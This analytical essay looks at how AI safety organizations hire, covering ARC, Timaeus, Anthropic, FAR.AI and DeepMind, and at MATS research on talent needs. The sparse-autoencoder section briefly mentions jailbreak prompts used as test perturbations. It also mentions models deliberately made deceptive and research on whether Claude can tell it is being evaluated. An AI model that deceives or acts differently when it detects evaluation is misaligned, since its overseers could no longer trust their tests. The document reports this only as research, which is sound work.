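Neither ARC nor Timaeus, a research group of about 20 people, insists on hiring agenda specialists. Each has built its work around a single theoretical program, so both should have stronger reasons than most organizations to insist on them.

Most successful applicants to ARC have a strong theoretical background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science. Experience with empirical machine learning helps but isn't necessary. Most of the team started as visiting researchers, typically for 10 weeks, and ARC sets significantly higher requirements for people it hires directly into permanent posts. A visit lets ARC see how someone works on its problems before deciding whether to hire them permanently.

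ARC also supervises fellows through MATS. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists among its essential requirements mathematical maturity, a background at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university, and an interest in ARC's wider agenda. ARC prefers people who can do productive research without a formal problem statement, and basic machine-learning engineering is an optional extra. The supervisors trained in fields other than AI safety. Jacob Hilton has a doctorate in set theory, Mike Winer's background is in statistical physics, and Victor Lecomte worked on computational complexity before moving to AI safety. These supervisors resemble the people Wentworth wants to recruit, though ARC's minimum for fellows is well below the level of a physics postdoc.

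ARC used to put more weight on knowledge of the field. In early 2022, it thought people who had considered the alignment problem at length, especially for very powerful AI systems, might fit especially well. In a later round, it wanted mathematicians whether or not they had worked on alignment. By then ARC had turned part of its agenda into more concrete mathematics. It was trying to develop formal heuristic arguments about neural networks. A machine could check these arguments as it checks a proof, but new evidence could overturn them. A mathematician can work on that without having thought for years about what a dangerous AI system might do, although someone who had thought about it presumably had to set the problem first.

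Timaeus works on singular learning theory, which relates what a neural network learns to the geometry of its loss landscape, the way the network's error changes as its weights change. When it advertised in April 2026, Timaeus expected applicants to have some familiarity with its research but did not require in-depth knowledge of the theory. It described three kinds of scientist:

- An experimentalist who can take experiments from toy models to models with more than 10 billion parameters.
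- A theorist with a graduate degree in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science.
- A statistician with deep expertise in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for exploring a huge space of possibilities by taking random steps. At Timaeus the space is the network's possible weights.

The statistician's post is highly specialized, but the specialty is a statistical method used in many sciences. Timaeus also wanted a research engineer to scale its experiments to models of around 100 billion parameters, and its requirements for that post did not include alignment research.

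Both organizations look for depth in a related subject and expect to teach the agenda. They probably have little choice, since few people know singular learning theory well and also want to work on alignment. It helps that someone senior already knows the agenda and can direct the newcomers. Scientists at Timaeus report to Daniel Murfet, its director of research, or to a project lead. A group without such a person could use the same advertisements to hire equally good mathematicians, but would have nobody to tell them which problems matter.

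### Lock-in and DeepMind's turn from sparse autoencoders

The main objection to specialists is that they may stay with an agenda after it has stopped working, because their reputation and the value of their skills depend on it. The knowledge that lets them see a method's faults also lets them think of one more way to fix it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is a good test of this objection because it had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders.

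In 2024, the team at Google DeepMind mainly aimed to scale autoencoders to larger models and study their basic science. Some of its members also improved the method that year. The usual sparsity penalty shrinks every feature activation, including those that should be large. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, introduced a version that determines in separate steps whether a feature is active and how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first step. Seven of the paper's eight authors were also among the eight people who published the team's negative results in 2025.

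#### The test

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. The team looked for a task that was objectively measurable, mattered to other people, and was one where autoencoders might do better than other methods. It chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data.

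The standard method is a linear probe. It takes the model's activations $x$ and estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + c)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $c$. This probe is dense, which means that it can use every number in $x$. The alternative was a sparse probe, which uses only a small set $S$ of $k$ autoencoder features:

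$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i(x) + c\Big)$$

The team expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe can fit accidental patterns in the training data, while a probe with a few meaningful features should have to rely on the concept itself.

To make the test hard, the researchers added jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. They also made harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. They trained the probes on some of these changes and kept others for the final test. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples.

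The dense probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the sparse probe did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to have an advantage. The researchers suspected that their autoencoders had seen too little chat, so they trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on $\hat{x}$, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations $x$. These did significantly worse than probes on $x$, apparently because the autoencoder was discarding information about harmful intent.

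The extra training on chat is a step a specialist would know to take. Without it, a defender of autoencoders could have blamed the training data. The comparison still had limits. The team used autoencoders to clean up the formatting of its data, which may have helped the linear probes, since they could otherwise have learned the wrong pattern. Those probes were also nearly perfect, so autoencoders had almost no room to do better on this task. They might still be better at tasks that linear probes do badly.

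#### How far the team moved

Smith and colleagues did not think their own result was enough to justify changing direction, but other groups had found similar failures in unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model, and in steering, which changes a model's behavior by editing its activations. The few clear successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks. The team therefore gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority and turned to other subjects, including models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive and the differences between versions of a model. It thought the interpretability field had probably invested too much in autoencoders.

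By December 2025 the change had broadened. The Google DeepMind team said it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering toward problems that bear directly on making AGI go well, chosen according to the team's comparative advantage. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first and designing new ones only after those have failed. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being evaluated, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-wrote both the gated autoencoder paper and the negative results.

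So specialists can turn away from a method they helped build, and those who did so here were among the people who knew it best. They also did it in public, which made it easier for others to follow. But their choice was easier than it would be for many specialists. Google employed them as interpretability researchers and could keep employing them after autoencoders lost favor, and their new subjects used many of their existing skills. They changed methods and widened their goals, but they didn't have to leave interpretability for debate or agent foundations, which would be a harder test.

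They didn't give up autoencoders completely, either. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released a new set for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. All six authors had also signed the negative results. They were responding to a surge of work that used such tools to trace how models carry out complex, multi-step behavior, but Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated that fundamental research on the method was no longer a priority. A skeptic could see the release as lock-in after all, but it is also consistent with their earlier position, since they had called autoencoders useful for debugging and had said only that they would not transform the field.

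Some critics think the team gave up too much. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that almost nobody, including Newton and Darwin, could say in advance how the most important breakthroughs would prove useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability research has extra overhead but must compete on task scores with methods that don't look inside the model, so the research that scores well survives even if it explains little. If these critics are right, the risk for this team was leaving too early rather than staying too long, and its specialists may have dropped an ambitious goal because their first good tool for it disappointed them.

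One reversal also can't show how often specialists change course. Researchers who continue with a failing method don't publish a post about it, so the known cases are mostly of people who changed course. ARC may provide a harder test. Christiano gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. He thinks its technical bet is specific enough that, if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. The mathematicians ARC chose for this problem would then have to find another one to work on there.

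## The case for one technical role

The Google DeepMind researchers who turned away from sparse autoencoders had also designed and trained them. People who favor a single technical role think research should usually work this way. They object to having a scientist plan an experiment, an engineer build it, and the scientist interpret the results, because they think this hides problems from the people who would understand them and slows everyone down.

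### What a hand-off costs

The person who writes and runs the code sees much that never appears in the results, such as crashed runs, skipped examples and wrongly scored answers. Most of this doesn't matter, but an engineer who doesn't know the experiment's purpose can't easily tell what does, and the scientist who could tell may never hear about it. The British study of emergent misalignment had this kind of trouble with its faulty evaluations and configuration error. Someone who understood both the code and the research question would have the best chance of catching such problems.

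Someone who knows both systems engineering and machine learning also has more solutions to choose from. Piskala borrows an example from Akihiro Matsukawa, who has written about research engineering. When many GPUs train a model together, they must keep combining their updates, which can take a lot of time. A systems engineer would speed up the communication. A machine-learning researcher might combine the updates less often and correct for the delay mathematically. Someone who knows only one of these fixes can't compare them. Anthropic faced a similar choice between speeding up its shuffle and dropping it.

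Invented numbers can illustrate the argument about speed. Suppose an experiment takes one day to build and run, and each hand-off adds a day of explaining and waiting. If a scientist hands a design to an engineer, who then hands back the results, each experiment takes three days. In 30 working days, the pair finishes 10 experiments, while one person who does everything finishes 30. The pair could run several at once, but not if each experiment depends on the result of the last.

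The advantage disappears if the scientist programs slowly. If the scientist would need five days to build what the engineer builds in one, the hand-off saves two days. So a single role should work best for short, exploratory experiments by people who are good at both kinds of work, and worst for large systems whose requirements can be written down in advance.

### Piskala's continuum

Piskala's January 2026 position paper is about AI companies in general, not safety teams. It places four jobs on a spectrum from inventing methods to putting them into products: research scientist, research engineer, applied scientist and machine-learning engineer. Piskala argues that large models have pushed these jobs together. Many of the best results appear only at large scale, so scientists have to understand distributed training, and engineers have to understand models well enough to debug them. A mixed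 team can test a new finding under realistic conditions right away and fix what goes wrong, instead of passing work from research to engineering to deployment. Piskala considers this way of working essential to OpenAI's work on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Besides job advertisements, Piskala relies on careers pages and a few accounts by people in the industry. Piskala acknowledges that companies' public material may describe their aspirations, and did not compare outcomes between organizations. This evidence can't establish Piskala's conclusion that blurring the boundary "has proven to be a competitive advantage". The companies in the paper also had money, computing power and talented staff. Several still hire scientists and engineers under separate titles.

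Piskala also describes the two jobs as more separate than the word "continuum" implies. The paper's skills table lists extensive code optimization for engineers but only the basics for scientists. Publications are the scientist's main output, while engineers are sometimes co-authors. Scientists often still hand their work to engineers for scaling. This supports the claim that the two jobs overlap widely, which is weaker than the claim that they should be one job.

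### Organizations that use a shared title

In July 2025, Anthropic's careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, contained the most explicit statement of this view. The company wrote that large models had dissolved the historical boundary between engineering and research, and that everyone it hired to do either had the title "member of technical staff". According to the page, engineers had as much input into the company's direction as anyone else, and all of its papers had engineers as authors, "often as first author". Piskala's account of Anthropic comes from an earlier copy of the same page, so it isn't independent support for these claims.

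By late November 2026, Anthropic had rewritten the page under the title *Shape how AI meets the world*. The company kept the claims about authorship and input, and still told applicants that engineers do lots of research and researchers do lots of engineering. It no longer mentioned the shared title or the dissolved boundary between research and engineering. But the new text is shorter in many places, so these omissions are weak evidence that Anthropic has given up either idea.

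FAR.AI also organizes its researchers as members of technical staff, with "significant overlap" between scientists and engineers, according to its August 2026 *Research Scientist* advertisement. Applicants for the scientist job take a 72-minute programming assessment. Once hired, they write machine-learning code alongside the engineers and get engineering mentorship through code review and pair programming. They are also responsible for research agendas, and FAR.AI looks for candidates with a doctorate or several years of research experience.

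In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) described the job on their safety team at Google DeepMind as "member of technical staff", though some people have more of an engineer's "flavour" and others more of a scientist's. The team requires its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers, but its engineers need not be experienced researchers. FAR.AI's mentoring also teaches engineering to scientists. The single role seems to demand more new skills from scientists than from engineers at both organizations. That would make sense if research is easier to pick up on the job than engineering, which is roughly what supporters of general engineers believe.

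### Anthropic's interpretability advertisements

Anthropic's job advertisements show in more detail how far it has merged the roles. The table compares the advertisement for *Research Engineer, Interpretability* from April 2026 with the one for *Research Scientist, Interpretability* from January 2026. Both jobs are on the team that scaled up sparse autoencoders.

| | Research engineer, April 2026 | Research scientist, January 2026 |
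|---|---|---|
| Background | 5 to 10 or more years of building software | Strong record of scientific research in any field |
| Interpretability | Curiosity about it; no research experience required | Some work on it already |
| Programming | Highly proficient in at least one language and productive in Python | Familiar with Python |
| Main duties | Build and maintain infrastructure, remove bottlenecks, design tools for researchers, help with safety audits | Develop methods, design and run experiments, analyze features and circuits, build infrastructure, communicate results |
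| Salary | $315,000 to $560,000 | $315,000 to $560,000 |

The salaries matched in January, but by April the scientist's range had risen. The other differences are larger. Someone with ten years' experience of large databases and no research could meet the engineer's requirements but not the scientist's. Anthropic told applicants for the scientist job, "Every team member writes code, designs and runs experiments, and interprets results." In April, the engineer's duties did not include experiments of their own. Anthropic wanted engineers who could translate researchers' needs into engineering solutions, which sounds much like the hand-off a single role is supposed to avoid.

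The engineer and scientist jobs used to be more alike. In April 2024, Anthropic listed the same four responsibilities for interpretability engineers and scientists, in a different order: develop methods, design and run experiments, build infrastructure and communicate results. Engineers needed significant software experience and a wish to learn more about interpretability. In an undated version of the engineer advertisement, probably from somewhat later, Anthropic required a research record and some interpretability work, in the same words it used for scientists, though it may have just copied the text.

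By January 2026, Anthropic was asking interpretability engineers for 5 to 10 or more years of software work, but it still wanted some experience of empirical AI research and expected them to analyze experiments. By April it had dropped both research requirements. The company explained that engineering and infrastructure had become a bottleneck as its research matured, and that it now used interpretability in safety audits of its most advanced models, with real deadlines. Hand-offs between researchers and engineers should cause the fewest problems in this situation, because a system for extracting activations has fairly stable requirements and many researchers use it. On this reading, the team outgrew the single role without rejecting the idea behind it. But the evidence is a handful of job advertisements, and engineers on the team may do more research than their job description lists.

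#### The sentence about boundaries

Both 2024 advertisements ended with a standard description of the company, in which Anthropic wrote, "We do not have boundaries between engineering and research", and added that it expected all technical staff to contribute to both as needed. The undated engineer advertisement still includes that sentence, but both interpretability advertisements from January 2026 and the later versions do not.

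The sentence had already disappeared from other teams' advertisements. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* advertisement lacked it by March 2025, though the neighboring sentences about big science and frequent research discussions remained word for word. Someone apparently removed just that sentence from the standard text, and Anthropic gave no public reason.

The deletion shows only that Anthropic stopped making the statement in these advertisements, not that it had restored the boundary between research and engineering. Four months after the March 2025 copy, its careers page still said that the boundary had dissolved. In the pre-training advertisement itself, Anthropic wanted engineers who viewed research and engineering as "two sides of the same coin" and could lead small research projects on their own. The deleted sentence had also committed Anthropic to little, since an engineer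 who does no research because nobody needs it is still contributing "as needed". The change in the interpretability engineer's duties is better evidence of a division of labor, but it concerns only one team.

Other teams at Anthropic divide research and engineering differently. In March 2026, the company used a single advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, for people who could describe themselves as both scientists and engineers. It had one set of requirements and one salary range, and the work included contributing ideas, figures and writing to research papers. By contrast, *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025) advertised a job on the team that builds Anthropic's reinforcement-learning systems. One of its sample projects is to write a fast, stable version of an algorithm "proposed by a researcher". The company may have one title, but how much research an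 engineer does seems to depend on the team.

### Separate interviews for one title

Anthropic's July 2025 careers page described its candidates as "strongly bimodal" in both engineering and research experience, meaning that on each measure most people had either a lot or a little. The company tailored its interviews to this and advised people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they would perform much better.

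A company might use separate interviews for engineering and research even if it wants everyone to do both. Suppose one candidate scores 9 out of 10 in engineering and 3 in research, another scores 3 and 9, and a third scores 6.5 in both. An interview that weighted the two skills equally would rank the third candidate first, with an average of 6.5 against 6 for each of the others. But a team that hired the first two would have someone excellent to turn to for either kind of problem, and each could learn from the other. If Anthropic believes that people can pick up their weaker skill at work, it should use separate interviews to look for great strength in one skill and be lenient about the other.

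A company can interview engineers and researchers differently and still give them the same title, because interviews measure what people can do when they arrive and the title concerns what they may do afterward. But a team with a deadline will tend to give a broken training job to whoever can fix it fastest, usually the person hired as an engineer. If this happens every week, the engineer gets better at fixing training jobs but gets little practice at research. A manager who wants one role in practice as well as in title has to assign some work to people who will do it more slowly at first, and give them the extra time.

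By the same reasoning, the team with two finalists can't use a shared title to choose between them. Anthropic could hire either, through different interviews, and expect each to grow toward the other's work. A team with money for only one person gets a single set of strengths and may have nobody to teach the new hire the rest, so it has more reason to look for the candidate who scores 6.5 in both.

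### Authorship and credit

Engineers who contribute to research often worry about whether they'll get credit, and a shared title removes one excuse for leaving them off a paper. Anthropic says that all its papers have engineers as authors and that engineers are often first authors. The first claim is weaker evidence that engineers get credit, because Anthropic's papers can have very long author lists. Its 2024 autoencoder paper had 26 authors, and it would be surprising if none had been engineers. The second claim is stronger, since the first author has usually done the largest share of the work. But Anthropic published no count, and an outsider would struggle to make one because a shared title doesn't show who joined as an engineer.

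Better data exist for research in general. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) matched each paper's authors to the people who had contributed to its code on GitHub. The full dataset had 138,596 papers, most of them from Papers with Code, which links preprints to their software. The analysis of research teams used 19,900 papers with 3 to 11 authors. Among first authors, 69.8% had contributed code, compared with 9.7% of middle authors and 7.6% of last authors. The average paper had about five authors, one of whom had written code.

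So the person who leads a paper usually writes code for it, much as supporters of a single role would like. The other authors mostly don't, which is consistent with the first author doing the hands-on work while colleagues advise and supervise. The study provides little evidence on whether papers improve when more of their authors write code. Each additional author who wrote code was associated with about 4.2% more citations on average, but the association was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for field, type of article and open access. Citations are also a crude measure of quality.

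About 28.6% of the papers had at least one code contributor whom the matching program couldn't link to an author. This overstates how often engineers go without credit. When Brown and colleagues checked 200 of these contributors by hand, 39% were not authors, 30.5% probably were authors whom the program had missed, and the rest were unclear. Some of the non-authors had done little, and even the most active quarter of them accounted for only about 11% of the changes submitted to their projects. Few people would expect authorship for correcting a line of documentation, but an engineer who made a tenth of the changes might reasonably expect it.

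Researchers who write code also tend to have a lower h-index, the largest number *h* for which a person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Controlling for number of papers, those who contributed code to every paper had an h-index about 62% lower than those who never did. Seniority probably explains much of this, because students write code and professors supervise. Among people who were usually first authors, the gap was only about 22%, and those who coded occasionally had an h-index about 15% higher than those who never coded. An engineer who hopes to move to a university might still worry about the gap, but one who plans to stay at Anthropic or Google DeepMind has less reason to if managers there reward working systems as much as papers.

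### Pay

A shared title doesn't mean equal pay. Anthropic's advertised salary ranges for the two interpretability jobs in San Francisco have moved apart, together and apart again:

| | Research engineer | Research scientist |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $280,000 to $520,000 | $280,000 to $600,000 |
| January 2026 | $315,000 to $560,000 | $315,000 to $560,000 |
| July 2026 | $315,000 to $560,000 | $350,000 to $850,000 |

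The July figures come from job-board copies of Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* (2026) and *Research Scientist, Interpretability* (2026), both listed on July 21. Another job board first recorded Anthropic's higher range for scientists on March 23. The listed requirements for scientists had stayed the same, so added requirements don't explain the increase. In 2024 the top of the scientist's range was already $80,000 above the engineer's, even though the advertisements denied any boundary between the two kinds of work. By July 2026 the difference was $290,000.

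Engineers don't always earn less, though. Anthropic offered reinforcement-learning engineers $500,000 to $850,000 in August 2026, with a minimum $150,000 above the interpretability scientist's. The ranges probably reflect the cost of attracting people with particular skills, and Anthropic may have been willing to hire more senior scientists than engineers. The ranges also leave out equity, which the company called a major part of its compensation in 2024. Anthropic doesn't publish actual pay, so the ranges can't show whether colleagues with the same title earn the same.

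### Say over direction

Anthropic told engineers in 2025 and again in 2026 that they would have as much input into the company's direction as anyone else. According to Farquhar and Shah, any member of Google DeepMind's safety team can object to a project and colleagues will listen. Both statements come from people who were recruiting, and neither specifies who makes the final decision.

In July 2026, FAR.AI advertised for a *Research Lead* to set a team's direction and mentor its members of technical staff, at a salary of $170,000 to $270,000 a year. The lead also has to write code and run experiments. FAR.AI's scientists and engineers can therefore share a title and most of their tasks while one person is responsible for the agenda.

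Even where everyone may speak, people who know the agenda have an advantage. If a team is deciding whether to abandon a method, an engineer who has spent a year keeping the experiments running may know how unreliable they are. A colleague who has also read reports of ten earlier failures can make a stronger case about what to try next. An organization that wants engineers to help choose experiments has to give them time to learn the agenda. They would need the study time and free conference attendance that FAR.AI offers its scientists.

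## Whether execution or direction is scarce

Each of the three hiring policies assumes something about what a research team lacks. A team with good ideas but no one to carry them out should hire an engineer, while a team with capable people but no good question to work on should hire someone who can set direction.

Whether execution or direction is scarce can change with a single hire. Suppose a team thinks of six experiments worth running each quarter but has the staff to run only four. An engineer who can run two more would let the team run all six. A second engineer would then add nothing unless someone thought of more experiments worth running.

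Whether a team with a long list of ideas needs more engineers depends on how good the ideas further down the list are. If the 20th idea is nearly as useful as the first, adding engineers will help for a long time. If the first three are far more useful than the rest, the team still lacks direction despite having plenty of ideas. The published evidence comes mostly from interviews in which employers described whom they wanted to hire, and nobody seems to have measured how good the untried ideas are.

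### Three kinds of researcher

MATS carried out the two main studies. In the winter and spring of 2024, it held 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. yams, Carson Jones and colleagues ("yams" is a username) wrote up the results in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. They promised the interviewees anonymity and reported a combined view instead of individual answers. They also sorted researchers into three archetypes:

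- Connectors link theories about AI risk to experiments and originate new agendas. Paul Christiano is one example.
- Iterators run experiments fast and use each result to decide what to try next. Examples include Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but contribute most by managing people and projects.

Iterators are more than general engineers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 podcast interview, Ryan Kidd of MATS described them as active researchers with strong research taste. They can also be agenda specialists, as Nanda is in interpretability. According to yams and colleagues, someone hired from outside AI safety may need six months or more of training to work as an Iterator, because the job requires deep knowledge of the subject.

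The study ranked what different employers and funders wanted:

| Type of organization | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Safety organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

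The safety teams at large companies had a long list of experiments to run, along with questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They wanted Iterators who could plan and run a series of experiments without stopping to write up each step. They also required very strong software skills, since many developers would struggle in a codebase as large as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

This is fairly good evidence that execution was scarce in 2024, but weaker evidence for hiring people who only do engineering. The smallest organizations put Iterators ahead of machine-learning engineers, so they apparently wanted staff who could also decide which experiments to run next.

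A reader familiar with hiring on Anthropic's interpretability team thought the study undervalued research engineers, because the team could not have scaled up its autoencoders without them. yams answered that research engineering is quite close to Iterator work but has different technical requirements. If so, some of the demand for Iterators was demand for engineers, but the study doesn't show how much.

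### Organizations built on one person's idea

Few employers in 2024 wanted Connectors, and small organizations wanted them least. Most small organizations start with one Connector who has an idea and hires a team to pursue it. A second Connector would either work on the founder's agenda, which makes little use of their main skill, or split a team of fewer than ten people between two agendas.

Employers were also wary of the applicants. Asked whether the organization could use another "big ideas" person, one employer said the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people don't have good ones. Several growing organizations wanted a manager with vision and research taste but found that people with those qualities tended to be worse at compromise. They prioritized people skills because their existing leaders could supply the vision. Most employers would still have made an exception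 for an experienced researcher with a record of important ideas.

Connectors could still be very scarce even though almost nobody advertises for one. One reader compared the question to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A company that already has one will probably say none, even if the economy would benefit from more companies. yams replied that MATS had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organizations. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that vacancies are also rare because anyone good at this work is already well known and has a job, often as head of an organization they founded.

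In the comments, yams said many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. Connectors would make up only 2% or 3% of new hires, but each might matter a great deal. yams, who had spent four or five months on the subject, guessed that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more in interpretability than 30 Iterators.

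MATS began the study to check the common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leadership. It found the claim somewhat accurate. The shortage was mostly at mid-sized organizations, and even there, people skills often mattered more than new ideas.

### Too few supervisors

For the second study, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviews focused on technical safety but included some people in policy and governance. Teichman described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

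The main finding was a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. Many talented beginners were entering the field, but a senior researcher can take on only so many before the quality of supervision falls. Organizations therefore looked for people who needed very little supervision. They relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trusted, because a bad hire would use up supervision they couldn't spare. Some thought three-month fellowships were too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance.

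A team short of supervisors may be unable to use another engineer even if it has plenty of good ideas. Suppose a senior researcher has 15 hours a week for supervision and each junior needs three. The team can take on five juniors, and a sixth would leave less time for the others. In the discussion of the first study, yams estimated that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 Iterators and accounts for about half of their output, so the manager is worth 2.5 to 5 of them. This estimate holds only if the organization could not have hired those Iterators without the manager. The reader who defended research engineers also said that the interpretability team's most important vacancy was for a manager.

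But supervision can mean keeping a project on schedule and noticing when a junior is stuck, which an Amplifier can do, or it can mean judging whether the project is worth doing. An engineer with ten years' experience may need no help with code and still need someone to choose the experiment. The senior people that employers described to Teichman could typically set a research agenda as well as work on their own, so part of the shortage of supervisors is probably a shortage of direction, though the study doesn't separate the two kinds of supervision.

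MATS found that employers still strongly preferred Iterators at the end of 2025, but most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. Kidd instead forecast in January 2026 that Amplifiers would probably be the most sought-after within a year or two, but said this depended on a personal prediction about AI progress. Neither Kidd nor the employers predicted a shift in demand toward engineers.

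#### Research and implementation at AI companies

Teichman found two tracks at the largest AI companies. Researchers try out new safety ideas, and implementers put them into production models without making those models worse at other things. Implementers need senior software skills, and companies find most of them among their own engineers. This matches Rohin Shah's account of his team at Google DeepMind. But Shah or a colleague may have been one of Teichman's anonymous interviewees, so the accounts may not be independent.

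A company with two tracks can be short of engineers in one and of people with research taste in the other. A shortage of implementers also does little to help most newcomers if companies fill those jobs from within. Internal headcount limits, rather than a shortage of talent, kept some large organizations from hiring more people even though they had the capacity to take them on.

### What other sources add

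BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, spoke with more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The managers had the most trouble finding people who cared deeply about AI risk and could own and lead work independently. BlueDot illustrated this with composite profiles. Its engineer turns vague requirements into working systems, and its lead researcher is a recognized expert who can take a study from the first question to publication. BlueDot doesn't say which of the two is harder to find.

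BlueDot also reported that applicants don't need years of experience in AI safety if they have done excellent work on similar projects elsewhere. That supports hiring strong engineers from outside the field. In the same post, however, BlueDot says that capable newcomers mainly lack context, and recommends its own course as the remedy. BlueDot has an interest in that conclusion, even though the course is free.

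Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of published work on the subject. Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, even though many programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Senior researchers who could mentor them were scarce, and research managers seemed especially hard to find. Zurek also suspected a shortage of leaders, but found no systematic data on them and no solid evidence that founders were scarce. A shortage of leaders might be hard to see from outside because, if a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may fill the vacancy out of duty.

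Zurek had been in the field for only four months and warned that the review depended heavily on MATS and Kidd. The review cites Teichman's study and BlueDot's interviews, so its agreement with them adds little independent evidence.

Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' abilities, told Business Insider in 2026 that METR could raise the funds it needed but could not find enough talent. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, METR had 35 staff, wanted to be many times larger and offered salaries of up to $503,000. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a similar shortage in organizations that might audit AI companies. A bill in Massachusetts would require independent risk evaluations roughly every four months, and there may not be enough people to do them. Neither report shows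 whether engineers or research leads are harder to find.

These sources broadly agree that people who can work independently are scarce and that beginners are not, but they otherwise cover different things. The 2024 study ranked the types of people employers wanted next, while the 2025 study focused more on what kept employers from hiring. BlueDot asked about hiring needs and mostly heard about personal qualities, and Barnes was discussing METR's total size. One employer could have given all these answers without knowing whether it would run out of good ideas or of people to test them.

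### The limits of asking employers

Anonymity probably made the interviewees more candid, but it also makes their answers hard to weigh. Neither MATS study reports how many people held each opinion, so readers can't tell whether a finding came from 25 people or from five especially persuasive ones. Accounts of the first sample also differ slightly. The published report lists funders, social scientists and policy experts among the 31 interviewees, while Kidd remembered them as lab leads and hiring managers from every AI safety organization MATS could find that was hiring. Organizations that weren't hiring may have been underrepresented, and the sample couldn't include organizations that didn't exist yet.

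Employers also tend to describe what would be convenient for them, and nearly any manager would like experienced staff who need no training, even in a field with no shortage. Leaving a job empty for a year or doubling the salary is better evidence of a shortage. METR's pay is evidence of this kind, although METR competes with AI companies that can offer equity. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers say they have the money and a clear need, but that applicants are "not at our bar". Employers set that bar themselves, so some of the shortage may come from setting it too high.

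MATS's admissions figures complicate the story about supervisors, because MATS reportedly turned away most of the people who recently applied to supervise. In the discussion of Kidd's November 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS was reported to have accepted every mentor applicant for summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Many of those rejected may have lacked experience, or MATS may not have had room for them. But MATS chooses mentors on the advice of a committee of 20 to 40 senior people, who may also reject experienced researchers whose agendas they doubt.

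A critic in the same discussion thought this had happened and accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, that both did important research, and that one seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research scholar. The critic later added that MATS was impressively well run and that their real dispute was with most of the field. The number of good supervisors therefore depends partly on who decides which agendas are worth supervising.

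#### What an employer wants and what the field lacks

Readers of the LessWrong copy of the first study, *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, raised a more basic objection. One argued that MATS had confused the help existing organizations wanted with the help the field needed to solve alignment. The organizations' requests are a good guide if they already know how to turn more effort into progress. If they don't, the field may need newcomers who try something else, whom these organizations may have no reason to hire. Even if Wentworth is right that most researchers work on the wrong problems, employers could truthfully report that they need more people like Bob.

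MATS answered that it had meant to describe existing jobs and funding, not what ought to exist. It changed the title from "in Technical AI Safety" to "of Technical AI Safety Teams". It also acknowledged that talented newcomers who wanted to do theory had few mentors, jobs or grants. The funders it interviewed preferred proposals on a few established agendas to many speculative new ones.

The critic thought this preference could sustain itself. If funders rarely pay newcomers to spend several years on an unfamiliar approach, few people will ask for such funding, and funders will see little evidence of demand. Kidd, who also makes grants, doubted that money alone would help. Even if far more were available, a young researcher with a stipend of one to three years might still lack mentors and useful feedback. On this account, supervisors are scarce both for people who might set new directions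 and for those who carry out existing ones.

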